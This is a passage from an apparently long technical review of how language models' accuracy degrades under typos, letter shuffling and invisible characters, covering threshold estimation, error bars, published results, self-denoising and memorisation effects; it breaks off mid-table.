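If the program chose new letters to corrupt at each noise level, the 11 per cent version might garble "earn" while the 22 per cent version left it intact. A change in the answer could then come from the choice of letters rather than the amount of noise. Nesting the levels, so that each one keeps the earlier corruptions and adds more, removes this problem within one series. The threshold still depends on the order in which the program corrupts the letters, so each task needs several series.

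Even with nesting, an answer can flip and then change back. This may happen because the model was close to a tie between two answers. Further damage can also undo a misreading. For example, one wrong letter turns "tutors" into "tumors", and a second turns it into a nonsense word, which the model may read as "tutors" from context. Taking the first flip as the threshold treats all such cases as breakdowns.

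The resulting bias is large because every additional level is another chance for a false alarm. As the previous section explained, answers sometimes flip without any noise. If this happens 5 per cent of the time at each level, independently, the chance of at least one false flip over 20 levels is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent.

A task that noise never affects would therefore get a false threshold nearly two times in three. A task whose true threshold is level 12 would get an estimate that is too low 43 per cent of the time. A finer grid makes this worse because it adds levels before the true threshold.

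Requiring the answer to differ from the clean one at two consecutive noise levels reduces the chance of a false alarm over 20 levels from 64 to about 4 per cent. Running each level three times and taking the majority answer reduces it only to 13.5 per cent and triples the number of runs. Both figures assume that false flips are independent. If the model alternates between two answers on a task, flips will be more frequent and will cluster, so the experimenter should measure how often the answer to each task changes without noise and report the unstable tasks separately.

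Bisection tests only five noise levels per task instead of 20, but a single false flip at the first level tested would confine the search to the wrong half of the range.

Some tasks never flip within the tested range. Their thresholds are censored, meaning the experimenter knows only that they lie above the highest level tested. Suppose seven tasks flip at 12, 16, 18, 22, 24, 28 and 32 per cent noise, and three are still unchanged at 40 per cent. Dropping those three gives an average of 21.7 per cent, which is too low because it leaves out the tasks that tolerate the most noise. Entering them as 40 gives 27.2 per cent, which is still too low because their thresholds are above 40. The median is 26 per cent regardless of how far above 40 they are. For more complicated data, survival analysis handles censored values directly. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the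 end of a study. Some tasks may never flip at any noise level, because the model can guess their answers from whatever the noise leaves intact.

Whole curves can be censored too. *CAVEWOMAN* compares the level at which a model's accuracy drops with the level at which the meaning of its replies changes. It reports that meaning changed first, or at the same level, in all 60 cases in which both thresholds were crossed. But this comparison leaves out the other 20 of its 80 cases. Any of those in which accuracy dropped while the meaning stayed within bounds would contradict the pattern, and an analysis that allowed for censoring would have counted them.

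Strong models can produce the opposite problem, with every result on one side of the threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) measured how small a flaw could get before models stopped rejecting it. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 70 flaws in the two families tested, so the table gives its threshold only as "below 0.01 %". GPT-6 Astra missed one of 34 flaws in one family. The software returned a slope of 193, but the paper marks this estimate as unbounded. When a single cutoff separates all the successes from all the failures, a steeper curve always fits better. Such data support only a bracket between two tested levels or a one-sided limit, with no slope.

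If each task's answer flipped once and stayed flipped as noise increased, 1 − F(e) would be the share of tasks with a threshold above e. A shallow accuracy curve can therefore come from tasks that each fail abruptly but at very different noise levels, and it doesn't show that the model gets gradually worse at any one task.

### Error bars

Dividing the standard error of accuracy by the slope of the accuracy curve gives a quick estimate of the threshold's standard error. Near the midpoint, the standard error of accuracy with 100 tasks is √(0.575 × 0.425 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. In the example, accuracy falls by 3 points per point of noise between the 20 and 30 per cent levels, so the threshold has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points of noise. A 95 per cent interval would run from about 21 to 27 per cent of letters. If the slope were half as steep, the threshold's standard error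 would double.

Resampling, also called the bootstrap, gives a better estimate because it covers the whole calculation, including the uncertainty in clean accuracy. Wichmann and Hill recommend a version that generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted curve and fits a new curve to each. *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex* did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the estimates.

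This version assumes that every reply is independent, as if a fresh coin were tossed each time. Language-model tests usually break the assumption by using the same tasks at every noise level and several noisy copies of each task. If a question is hard, all its copies are likely to fail together. It is safer to resample the actual results in two stages:

1. Draw as many tasks as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
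2. For each task drawn, do the same with its noise draws, keeping all the levels of a nested series together. Include the task's clean replies as well.
3. Recalculate clean accuracy, the curve and the threshold. If the guessing floor was measured rather than known, recalculate that too.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the middle 95 per cent of the thresholds.

If some repetitions produce no crossing, the experimenter should count them as censored instead of discarding them.

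To see why both stages matter, suppose that half the variation in correct answers near the midpoint comes from differences between tasks, and the other half comes from the noise draw and the model's randomness.

| Tasks | Noisy copies of each | Replies per level | Error in accuracy | Error in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |
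| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |

Using ten copies of each task requires as many replies as using ten times as many tasks, but it reduces the error far less. Treating the 1,000 replies in the second row as independent would give an estimated error of 0.5 points, when the real error is 1.2.

Tao and colleagues discuss the related mistake of treating a stable average as evidence that the model responds consistently to different typos in the same prompt. When they redrew the noise for a whole data set, the overall score varied by about 7 per cent with 50 sentence pairs but only 2.3 per cent with 1,379. The variation for any single sentence doesn't shrink as the data set grows.

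Repeating the test with a few random seeds can also understate the error. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* used three seeds, each selecting 1,000 tasks and new noise, and found that accuracy typically varied by less than one percentage point. But the test set of GSM8K, one of its benchmarks, has only 1,319 problems, so any two selections share about three-quarters of their tasks. The small spread mostly shows that the result is repeatable on those problems, and is weaker evidence of how the model would do on new ones.

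Software for fitting psychometric functions can allow for some of the extra variation. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt et al., 2016) presents a method for results that scatter more than independent trials would, and the University of Tübingen's free toolbox *Psignifit* fits this kind of model. The toolbox widens the error bars when the points lie too far from the curve. It can't detect an error that moves all the points together, as an unusually hard set of tasks would, so it doesn't replace resampling the tasks.

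To compare two models, the experimenter should give both the same corrupted prompts, resample the same tasks for both, and calculate the difference between their thresholds for each resample. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. The two thresholds can therefore differ reliably even when their individual error bars overlap.

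## How much noise models tolerate, and how they recover the text

Zhuo and colleagues report the widest set of accuracy curves on one task, in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They gave GSM8K word problems to DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama models, some of which also have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Counting those modes separately, they tested 14 models. They damaged 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of the eligible words, either with the four-edit Typo-Method or by shuffling the letters. In a separate test, they inserted one to three invisible characters after every visible one.

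These are the typo results for six of the models. The last column, interpolated from the others, gives the share of words that must contain typos for accuracy to fall to half its value on clean prompts.

| Model | Clean | 30% of words | 50% | 70% | 100% | Half of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 74.8% | 61.4% | 45.7% | 16.0% | 68% of words |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 69.0% | 52.8% | 35.9% | 11.9% | 56% |
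| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 6.9% | 46% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 61.6% | 37.6% | 18.5% | 2.7% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 48.2% | 29.5% | 12.2% | 1.1% | 31% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 17.2% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 21% |

On GSM8K, half of clean accuracy is close to the comprehension threshold, because the model has to produce a whole number itself and guesses are rarely right. With typos in every word, Qwen3-30B scored only 1.1 per cent, even though the numbers in the problems were left intact.

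At DeepSeek-Reasoner's threshold, two words in three contain four errors each. People typing on phones leave errors in about one five-letter word in nine, usually only one per word. The experiment can't show what such light damage would do, because the lowest level it tested was 30 per cent of words, and at that level Qwen3-30B had already lost almost half its accuracy.

When the researchers applied the four kinds of error separately, deleting a letter did the most harm and inserting one did the least. No single kind lowered accuracy by more than 40 per cent, but all four together brought it almost to zero.

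The same six models did much better with shuffled letters, while invisible characters split them widely.

| Model | 30% of words shuffled | 70% | 100% | 1 invisible character | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 91.9% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 87.5% | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.8% | 57.4% | 35.8% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
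| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 81.5% | 61.2% | 38.4% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.6% | 51.3% | 40.7% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.5% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner showed no threshold for either kind of noise. Shuffling can't go beyond 100 per cent of words, so this task has no harsher setting to try. The researchers could have tested four or five invisible characters per letter, and a threshold may well lie there.

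### The ranking depends on the noise

Llama-3.1-70B beats Qwen3-30B at every level of typos, and its threshold is 15 points higher. But with one invisible character per letter, Qwen leads by 43.4 per cent to 10.0. The order can also change within one noise family. Llama is six points ahead with 70 per cent of words shuffled but five points behind with all of them shuffled.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that Llama models are generally less robust than the others. The results for invisible characters support this, but the results for typos don't. With typos, Llama-3.1-70B also beats Qwen3-235B in non-thinking mode, even though the Qwen model has more than three times as many parameters. Any gap between makers could also come partly from the language of the instructions, which was Chinese for DeepSeek and Qwen and English for Llama.

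Larger models in the Qwen3 family generally tolerate noise better, but with one invisible character per letter, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.8 per cent of the problems and the 14-billion one 11.7. Thinking helped with some kinds of noise and hurt with others. It raised Qwen3-235B's score from 50.3 to 68.4 per cent with typos in 30 per cent of words, but when every word was shuffled, the thinking version scored 58.0 per cent and the ordinary one 71.6.

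The length of the prompt matters more for some noise than for other noise. The researchers put an irrelevant story about an arcade-game player in front of each problem and made it longer in three steps. With one invisible character per letter, Qwen3-30B fell from 43.4 per cent without the story to 37.0, 28.9 and finally 5.2. With typos in 30 per cent of words it did better with the story than without it, at 58 to 61 per cent against 48.2. (The same set of results gives one clean score as 3.5 per cent, between neighbours of 93.6 and 93.2, which must be a misprint. The scores for complete shuffling with a story look wrong as well.)

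Tao and colleagues suggest why rankings change. When they removed whole words, models with very different designs declined along nearly the same curve, but with character noise the curves separated. A single changed letter makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word differently, whereas a missing word leaves the other tokens mostly unchanged. How much a typo lowers a model's performance would then depend on what the model has learned about unusual splits, which varies between models. In a test of eight models that represent sentences as lists of numbers, the scattered curves converged after the same brief extra training, so design alone can't have caused the scatter.

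Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to tolerance. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user's request is for. Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8 per cent, but with typos it lost nearly nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B, which lost only 1.3. The factor of nine is uncertain, since 1.3 points on 500 requests is six or seven answers and the test used one random draw of typos. But the other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26 points, which is too wide a range for chance to explain.

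### Lighter typos, other tasks and other languages

MulTypo, which makes one keyboard slip per typo, covers the milder noise that the GSM8K curves leave out. Zhao and colleagues used it to test 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with up to 13 billion parameters. At a typo rate of 10 per cent, about the rate people leave in real text, the instruction-tuned models (those given extra training to follow requests) lost between 4 and 10 per cent of their average score.

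| Family | Smallest model | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models lost less in two of the families. The percentages probably understate the damage to the smallest models, whose scores are closer to chance and so have less room to fall.

The guessing floor also affects the comparison between tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that typos harm mathematical reasoning most and that language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, is relatively robust. Qwen's average score on the maths problems fell from around 40 to around 27 at a typo rate of 70 per cent, while its inference score barely moved at a typo rate of 10 per cent. But each inference question has three possible answers, so a model that guesses without reading the question still gets about a third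 of the questions right.

The next table allows for this, using the paper's scores for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over four languages. It starts at a typo rate of 10 per cent because the paper gives no scores without typos for this test.

| Task | Score at 10% typos | Score at 70% typos | Guessing floor | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | 43.4 | 31.3 | 25 | 66% |
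| Language inference, three options | 55.8 | 43.2 | 33 | 56% |
| Reading comprehension, four options | 76.6 | 61.9 | 25 | 29% |
| Maths word problems | 53.8 | 38.8 | about 0 | 28% |

By this measure, maths tolerates typos better than inference does. MulTypo leaves numbers intact, which may help. The result also depends on how the typos are generated. With naive typos that ignore the keyboard layout, the same model's maths score fell 74 per cent, from 46.9 to 12.0, and maths became slightly more fragile than inference.

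The same experiment included a third source of errors, WikiTypos, which consists of real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. The paper's scores suggest that MulTypo was the least harmful of the three, since it did the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons, although the paper places its effect between those of naive typos and WikiTypos. At 70 per cent, the maths score was 38.8 with MulTypo and 16.4 with WikiTypos. WikiTypos is an imperfect standard because some of its edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which isn't a typo. Still, real errors may lower models' scores more than MulTypo's results imply.

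Instruction tuning raised scores without making models noticeably more tolerant of noise. Gemma's tuned models fell from around 48 to 33 on the maths problems at a typo rate of 40 per cent. Tuned models often lost at least as many points as untuned ones, though they also had more points to lose because they started higher. Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised scores but left the gap between clean and noisy text about the same.

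Language made a larger difference. At a typo rate of 10 per cent, Gemma's score fell by 11.9 per cent in Russian, 10.6 per cent in Bengali and 1.5 per cent in German, but rose by 2 per cent in English. The researchers conclude that models tolerate noise best in languages that have plentiful training text and use the Latin alphabet, and they describe English as consistently among the most robust. But for Qwen, English ranked fifth of eight, behind French, German, Russian and Arabic.

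Okewunmi, James and Fajemila (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA*, found a wider gap using three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They altered each character of a question independently, at rates from 10 to 40 per cent. Performance declined gradually in English and much faster in Yorùbá, a West African language. At 40 per cent, GPT-4o's comprehension score in Yorùbá was less than half its clean value, and the other two models' scores fell by similar amounts. A model acting as judge gave these scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the lowest possible score is 1, losing more than half the clean score means falling more than halfway to the minimum, so GPT-4o's threshold must lie below 40 per cent of characters.

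The English scores are perhaps more surprising, because replacing 40 per cent of letters leaves only 8 per cent of five-letter words intact. Yorùbá may also have less redundancy, because it marks tone with accents and changing an accent can turn one word into another.

### Models released in 2026

No one appears to have published a full curve of accuracy against noise rate for a flagship model released in 2026. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* provides the nearest evidence, a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at a single noise rate of 10 per cent. With little reasoning, the model averaged 90.8 per cent on four clean benchmarks and lost 9.3 points to keyboard typos, compared with 8.0 for the older GPT-4o. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points on average and up to 23 on a single benchmark.

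The paper concludes that longer reasoning can't compensate for damaged input and seems to carry early misreadings forward. This conflicts with the typo results for Qwen3, where thinking added 13 to 18 points at the lowest noise level. The GPT-4o test used only 100 problems per benchmark, so a five-point difference between two average drops could be chance. Reasoning may also help some models and hurt others. Results at a single noise level can't settle the question or give a threshold for either setting.

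*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a smaller 2026 model, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on multiple-choice questions damaged at five levels of intensity. Korean writing groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, so one wrong letter changes a whole block. Wrong or missing jamo consistently lowered Gemini's accuracy more than missing spaces did, even with a prompt instruction to expect typos and infer the intended meaning. Qwen3-235B showed the same pattern.

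### The noisy-channel rule

To recover a damaged word, a reader can combine two kinds of knowledge: which words make sense in the sentence, and how each of them might have turned into the letters on the page. Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues, in *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, use a standard formula for this:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

P(intended) is the probability of a word before the reader looks at its letters. P(seen | intended) is the probability that noise would turn that word into what the reader sees. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the reader multiplies the two numbers for each candidate word and then scales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

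Someone who types "coar" may have meant "coat" and hit R instead of the neighbouring T, or may have meant "car" and added a stray O. The first slip is ten times as likely as the second, a ratio invented for this example.

| Sentence | Candidate | P(intended) | P(seen given intended) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She bought a coar for the winter. | coat | 0.90 | 0.005 | 98.9% |
| | car | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 1.1% |
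| She parked her coar outside. | coat | 0.01 | 0.005 | 9.2% |
| | car | 0.99 | 0.0005 | 90.8% |

In the second sentence, the context is stronger evidence for the intended word than the keyboard layout. If noise also garbled "parked", the reader would lose the clue that made "car" likely. This is one reason accuracy can fall quickly once many words are damaged.

People adjust their expectations about noise to match the errors they see. Ryskin and colleagues asked 293 people, and then another 880, to retype 95 sentences and correct any mistakes the speaker seemed to have made. Some readers saw 20 sentences with a missing word, such as "in the nick time". Others saw extra words, swapped words, a mixture of all three errors, or no errors. Everyone also saw odd sentences that they could repair in more than one way, such as "The bat swung the player."

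In the larger experiment, readers' odds of repairing an odd sentence by adding a word were nearly four times as high after the missing-word sentences as after the mixture. Their odds of repairing one by reordering words were more than twice as high after the swapped-word sentences. Sentences with extra words had no clear effect of this kind. So readers seem to learn what kinds of errors to expect, as well as how many.

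The rule describes an ideal reader, and these experiments don't show that language models follow it. It is still useful for separating information that noise has destroyed from information a model has failed to use. Invisible characters destroy no information, so Llama-3.1-70B fell to 10.0 per cent entirely because it failed to recover the text. With four typos in every word, several originals may fit the same string, so even an ideal reader would make some mistakes.

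### Why shuffled words are still readable

Shuffling a word's letters loses little information because few English words are anagrams of each other. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted the words that shuffling makes ambiguous in the British National Corpus, a collection of English texts. If a reader ignores the order of the inner letters, 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words look the same as at least one other word, as "form" and "from" do. Ignoring the order of all the letters raises the number to 13,904, or 1.3 per cent of the vocabulary.

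These shares understate the problem, because many of the ambiguous words are common. When all letters are shuffled, the ambiguous words include "with", "how" and "there". Multiplying the number of ambiguous words by their average frequency gives about 36 million occurrences, or more than a third of a corpus of roughly 100 million words. But most of the words they can be confused with are obscure. For example, "with" can be confused only with "whit".

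A model can usually resolve the remaining cases when it has the rest of the sentence. Sperduti and Moreo removed the ambiguous word from 36 million sentences and had BERT, a small language model from 2018, choose which of the possible words belonged in the gap. It chose correctly 97 per cent of the time. Always choosing the more common word would also do well, and the paper gives no such baseline, so it is uncertain how much context helped. BERT did much worse on some pairs. It recovered "spectre", which has the same first and last letters as "sceptre", in only 39 per cent of cases. The rest of each sentence was also free of noise, whereas in the GSM8K test with every word shuffled, a model has to work out each word and its context together.

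The researchers also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on altered text. With the inner letters of longer words in alphabetical order, the model averaged 67.5 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 71.2 for one trained on clean text. Four times as much training raised the score to 70.9. With all the letters in alphabetical order, the score stayed at 69.4 however long the training lasted. Alphabetized text is much easier to learn from than randomly shuffled text, because "baker" always becomes "abekr", which the model can learn as a new spelling, while random shuffling can produce up to 120 forms of the word.

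### Asking the model to clean up first

Self-denoising means asking a model to repair a damaged prompt before using it. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared self-denoising with other repairs on two fairly small models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. They damaged only the instruction, for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They used worst-case noise, searching for the edits that lowered accuracy most, and left the names of the possible answers unchanged.

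The table gives the share of clean accuracy that the models lost.

| Repair | After word substitutions | After character edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Replacing words with more predictable ones | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Majority vote over several cleaned versions | 13.0% | 3.7% |
| Training to represent damaged and clean text alike | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Self-denoising | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Self-denoising, repeated up to five times | 12.5% | 1.5% |
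| Repeated self-denoising by a model trained for it | 7.2% | 3.0% |

Plain self-denoising repaired about four-fifths of the damage from character edits but only a quarter of that from word substitutions. A misspelled word is visibly wrong and still resembles the original, whereas a fluent substitute contains neither clue.

Replacing words with more predictable ones did more harm than good. The method hides each important word and fills the gap with whatever makes the instruction most predictable. This may have done harm because the method uses only the P(intended) term of the noisy-channel rule and leaves out P(seen | intended), so it ignores the letters that the noise left intact.

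For the GSM8K problems, Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B that the text contained invisible noise and asked it to remove the noise and then solve the problem, all in one reply. In another version, they included one worked example of the cleaning.

| Model and noise | No help | Told to clean the text | Shown an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 1 invisible character | 43.4% | 66.0% | 78.8% |
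| Qwen3-30B, 2 invisible characters | 4.7% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, 3 invisible characters | 2.6% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 1 invisible character | 10.0% | 16.2% | 50.8% |

A single example of how to deal with the noise multiplied Llama's score by five. The model evidently had much of the ability it needed but didn't apply it without help. This also explains why worked examples made so little difference to MulTypo's results. They demonstrated the task but not how to deal with the noise, which is the part the model was missing.

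### What happens when the model writes no clean copy

Models seem to do much of the recovery before they write anything. To test this, Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B problems with visible noise and told it either to rewrite each problem first or not to rewrite it. With neither instruction, it tried to write a clean copy in almost every reply, except at the harsher typo levels.

| Noise | No extra instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
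|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of words shuffled | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| 70% shuffled | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| 100% shuffled | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| Typos in 30% of words | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| Typos in 50% | 29.5% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
| Typos in 70% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |

Banning the model from rewriting the problem before solving it lowered accuracy by at most eight points, so the model kept most of its accuracy without that step. A model may still restate parts of the problem as it works through the arithmetic, so the test doesn't eliminate all rewriting.

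Rewriting helped when up to half the words were shuffled. With typos in 30 per cent of words, the gain is reported in the paper as an improvement too, but it was only half a percentage point, or about seven problems out of 1,319. At higher typo levels, telling the model to rewrite the text lowered accuracy. A model that can't read the text has to invent part of the rewritten text, and may then solve the invented problem.

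The model's copies are further evidence that recovery starts earlier. When invisible characters split "the" into separate letters, the model wrote "the" as one ordinary token, so it had already recognised the word by the time it wrote it. It did this even when the worked example spelled out its clean text letter by letter.

Qwen3-30B's sorting of its own replies by whether they contain an accurate clean copy becomes doubtful as the noise gets worse. With typos in every word, it put 16.2 per cent of all replies in the accurate group, yet only 3.3 per cent of those replies reached the right answer. The model solves 94 per cent of clean problems, so most of these "accurate" copies must have contained errors that the sorting had missed. (The original noise might also keep interfering after the model has copied the problem correctly, but hardly to this extent.)

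### Reading words in pieces

To correct a garbled word, a model must first recognise words split into unfamiliar tokens. Large models do this well. In a test by Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-30B performed only slightly worse when it had to read clean problems one character at a time, while smaller models depended much more on their usual tokens.

| Model | Usual tokens | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
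| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

This may be part of why small models fail so early on every kind of character noise. Qwen3-0.6B loses more than half its accuracy even when the noise leaves every letter present and in order.

Jain and colleagues studied how this ability develops. Retokenization changes how a text is split into tokens while leaving every character the same, and models normally see only one split of each text in training. The researchers took copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at successive stages of training and compared its internal state (the numbers it computes for the last token of the prompt) under the usual split and under random ones. Although nothing in the training was designed to reduce the differences, they shrank in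 nearly every layer as training went on, but never disappeared. In the last layer they grew, but that layer only rescales the previous layer's output, so the growth may have more to do with scale than with how the model reads the text.

The differences that remain affect the answers. Jain and colleagues ran the same maths and programming problems several times, with a different random split each time. The unusual splits sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one on easy problems, but on some other problems they led to correct programs that the model hadn't produced in repeated attempts with the usual split. Tolerance of unusual splits rose with general performance, most sharply when the model moved from training on ordinary text to training on example instructions and answers.

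These tests leave every character intact, so they isolate only one of the problems that typos cause. Qwen3-30B lost 2.7 points with single-character tokens, but 53 points when the letters in every word were shuffled. Most of the larger loss must come from the difficulty of working out the order of the letters.

### Explanations that still need a test

Zhuo and colleagues attribute models' tolerance of shuffled letters to rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position by rotating its vector through an angle that depends on that position. Neighbouring letters get similar angles, so the model might recognise a word from its letters regardless of their order.

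The idea is plausible, but they ran no experiment on it. One could test it by training two models that differ only in position method and giving both the same shuffled text. Position method can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama models all use the same one, yet their scores with every word shuffled range from 0.8 to 90.4 per cent.

To explain how models recover text from among invisible characters, the researchers point to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens more than others. They found parts of Qwen3-14B that attend mainly to the visible characters and largely ignore the noise. But they observed this with three invisible characters per letter, a noise level at which Qwen3-14B solves 0.3 per cent of the problems, so attending to the right characters isn't enough for a model to understand the text.

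In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) ran a damaged prompt through a model, replaced the model's internal numbers at one position and stage of processing with those from the clean prompt, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. A large change means that the position matters for the answer at that stage. They tested small models trained on number sequences (such as 2, 4, 6, 8) and language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

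In the first layer of one small model, a replacement at a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of one at an undamaged position. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacements at undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all the effect was at the final position, where the model produces its answer. The large models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task. So the damage's influence spreads early from the damaged words to the rest of the text, and after that it is too late to correct the words themselves. The small models had seen only clean sequences in training, so some tolerance can develop without training on noise.

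Garg and Beck could partly predict failures before the models began to answer. They trained a simple classifier on the large models' activations after the first layer. Given one prompt that would fail and one that would succeed, the classifier rated the failing prompt as riskier 78 per cent of the time. The tenth of prompts it rated riskiest contained about a quarter of all failures, 2.6 times as many as a random tenth would. An application could ask the user to retype those prompts, but it would miss the other three-quarters of failures.

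Extra training on moderately damaged sequences greatly increased noise tolerance, at least in the small model. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell to 50 per cent when noise had hit 40 per cent of the numbers. Afterwards, accuracy didn't fall that far until noise had hit 90 per cent, and there was no measurable loss on clean sequences. However, number sequences are an unusually favourable case. In a sequence of 100 numbers that always rises by 2, the ten that survive are more than enough to work out the next one, and few word problems contain that much repetition.

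## When a model answers correctly without reading the task

A model can also answer correctly despite heavy noise because it doesn't need the damaged text. In the baker's problem, the clean numbers alone may be enough for a model to guess 4 × 6 − 15. An anchor is an uncorrupted clue, like those numbers, from which a model can guess the task. Other anchors include a descriptive function name in a programming task, the answer options in a multiple-choice question, and a clean document next to a corrupted question. Similarly, if a model has memorised a problem, a few recognisable words may be enough for it to recall the rest.

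### Memorised problems

Benchmark problems get into training data by several routes. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched web text for copies of benchmark questions. It found that other benchmarks and online quizzes had reused GSM8K problems, and that blogs and papers had quoted questions from other benchmarks as examples. For most of the contaminated entries, the web text contained both the question and the answer word for word.

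In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation by giving models only the first 60 per cent of each problem's text and checking whether the reply contained the missing words and the correct answer. They used MATH-500, a well-known set of 500 maths problems, and a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025.

| Problems and measure | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
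|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, missing text reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500, correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, missing text reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen wrote out the missing text of more than half the MATH-500 problems. LiveMathBench may be harder, but that wouldn't explain this result. With only the first 40 per cent of each problem, Qwen still gave the correct answer 41.2 per cent of the time. A noise test that deleted the rest of the text would have counted those correct answers as tolerance.

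Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3, the family behind many of the GSM8K results in the previous section. Whatever those models had memorised didn't help them much against heavy noise, since Qwen3-30B solved almost none of the problems with typos in every word. Recall probably depends on recognising some of the text, which the truncation test allows by leaving the opening words clean. Memory may therefore help most at moderate noise, where a problem is recognisable but hard to read in full. The threshold usually lies in this range.

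Correct answers to badly damaged questions don't prove memorisation. In a case study from *LogitTrace* (2025), a model received only a few keywords from a problem and still produced the correct answer with full reasoning. *LogitTrace* treats this as a sign of recall, but the model may have rebuilt the question from the keywords, a skill that a noise test is meant to reward.

Tests for memorisation do not always find it. *KMMMU* (2026) gave three leading models the first 35 per cent of Korean exam questions along with their images, and found no strong evidence that the models had memorised the rest. It also tried adding the exam's name and year as a hint.

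*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses noise to look for contamination. One or more copies of a model rewrite each of 100 multiple-choice questions, deleting some information and adding irrelevant text, and another copy answers from the rewrites. The researchers take a consistently higher score than with a faithful copy of the question as a sign that the rewrites have triggered memorised material. This is weak evidence, because the rewriting model may work out the answer and leave hints, and several rewrites together may be clearer than one copy of the question. A grading fault can also raise scores under noise, as it did for Haiku.

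### Function names

A programmer who sees an empty function called `longest_palindrome` that takes a piece of text can write it without reading the instructions. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, measured how much such names help language models. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, removed the worked examples and constraints, and edited each description in up to ten cumulative steps. They used three kinds of edit:

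- Progressive deletion removed 10 per cent of the remaining tokens at each step but left punctuation and code intact.
- Jargon substitution replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical one.
- Word swaps changed a single word to alter the meaning, for example from "max" to "min".

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the words for the second and third kinds. Each problem appeared once with its original function name and once with the name replaced by `solved`. The researchers ran the resulting Python code on the original problem's tests, so a pass means the model solved the original task, even if the edited text described a different one.

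| Edit | Pass rate with the name | Pass rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, at the deepest level | above 85% | 65% |
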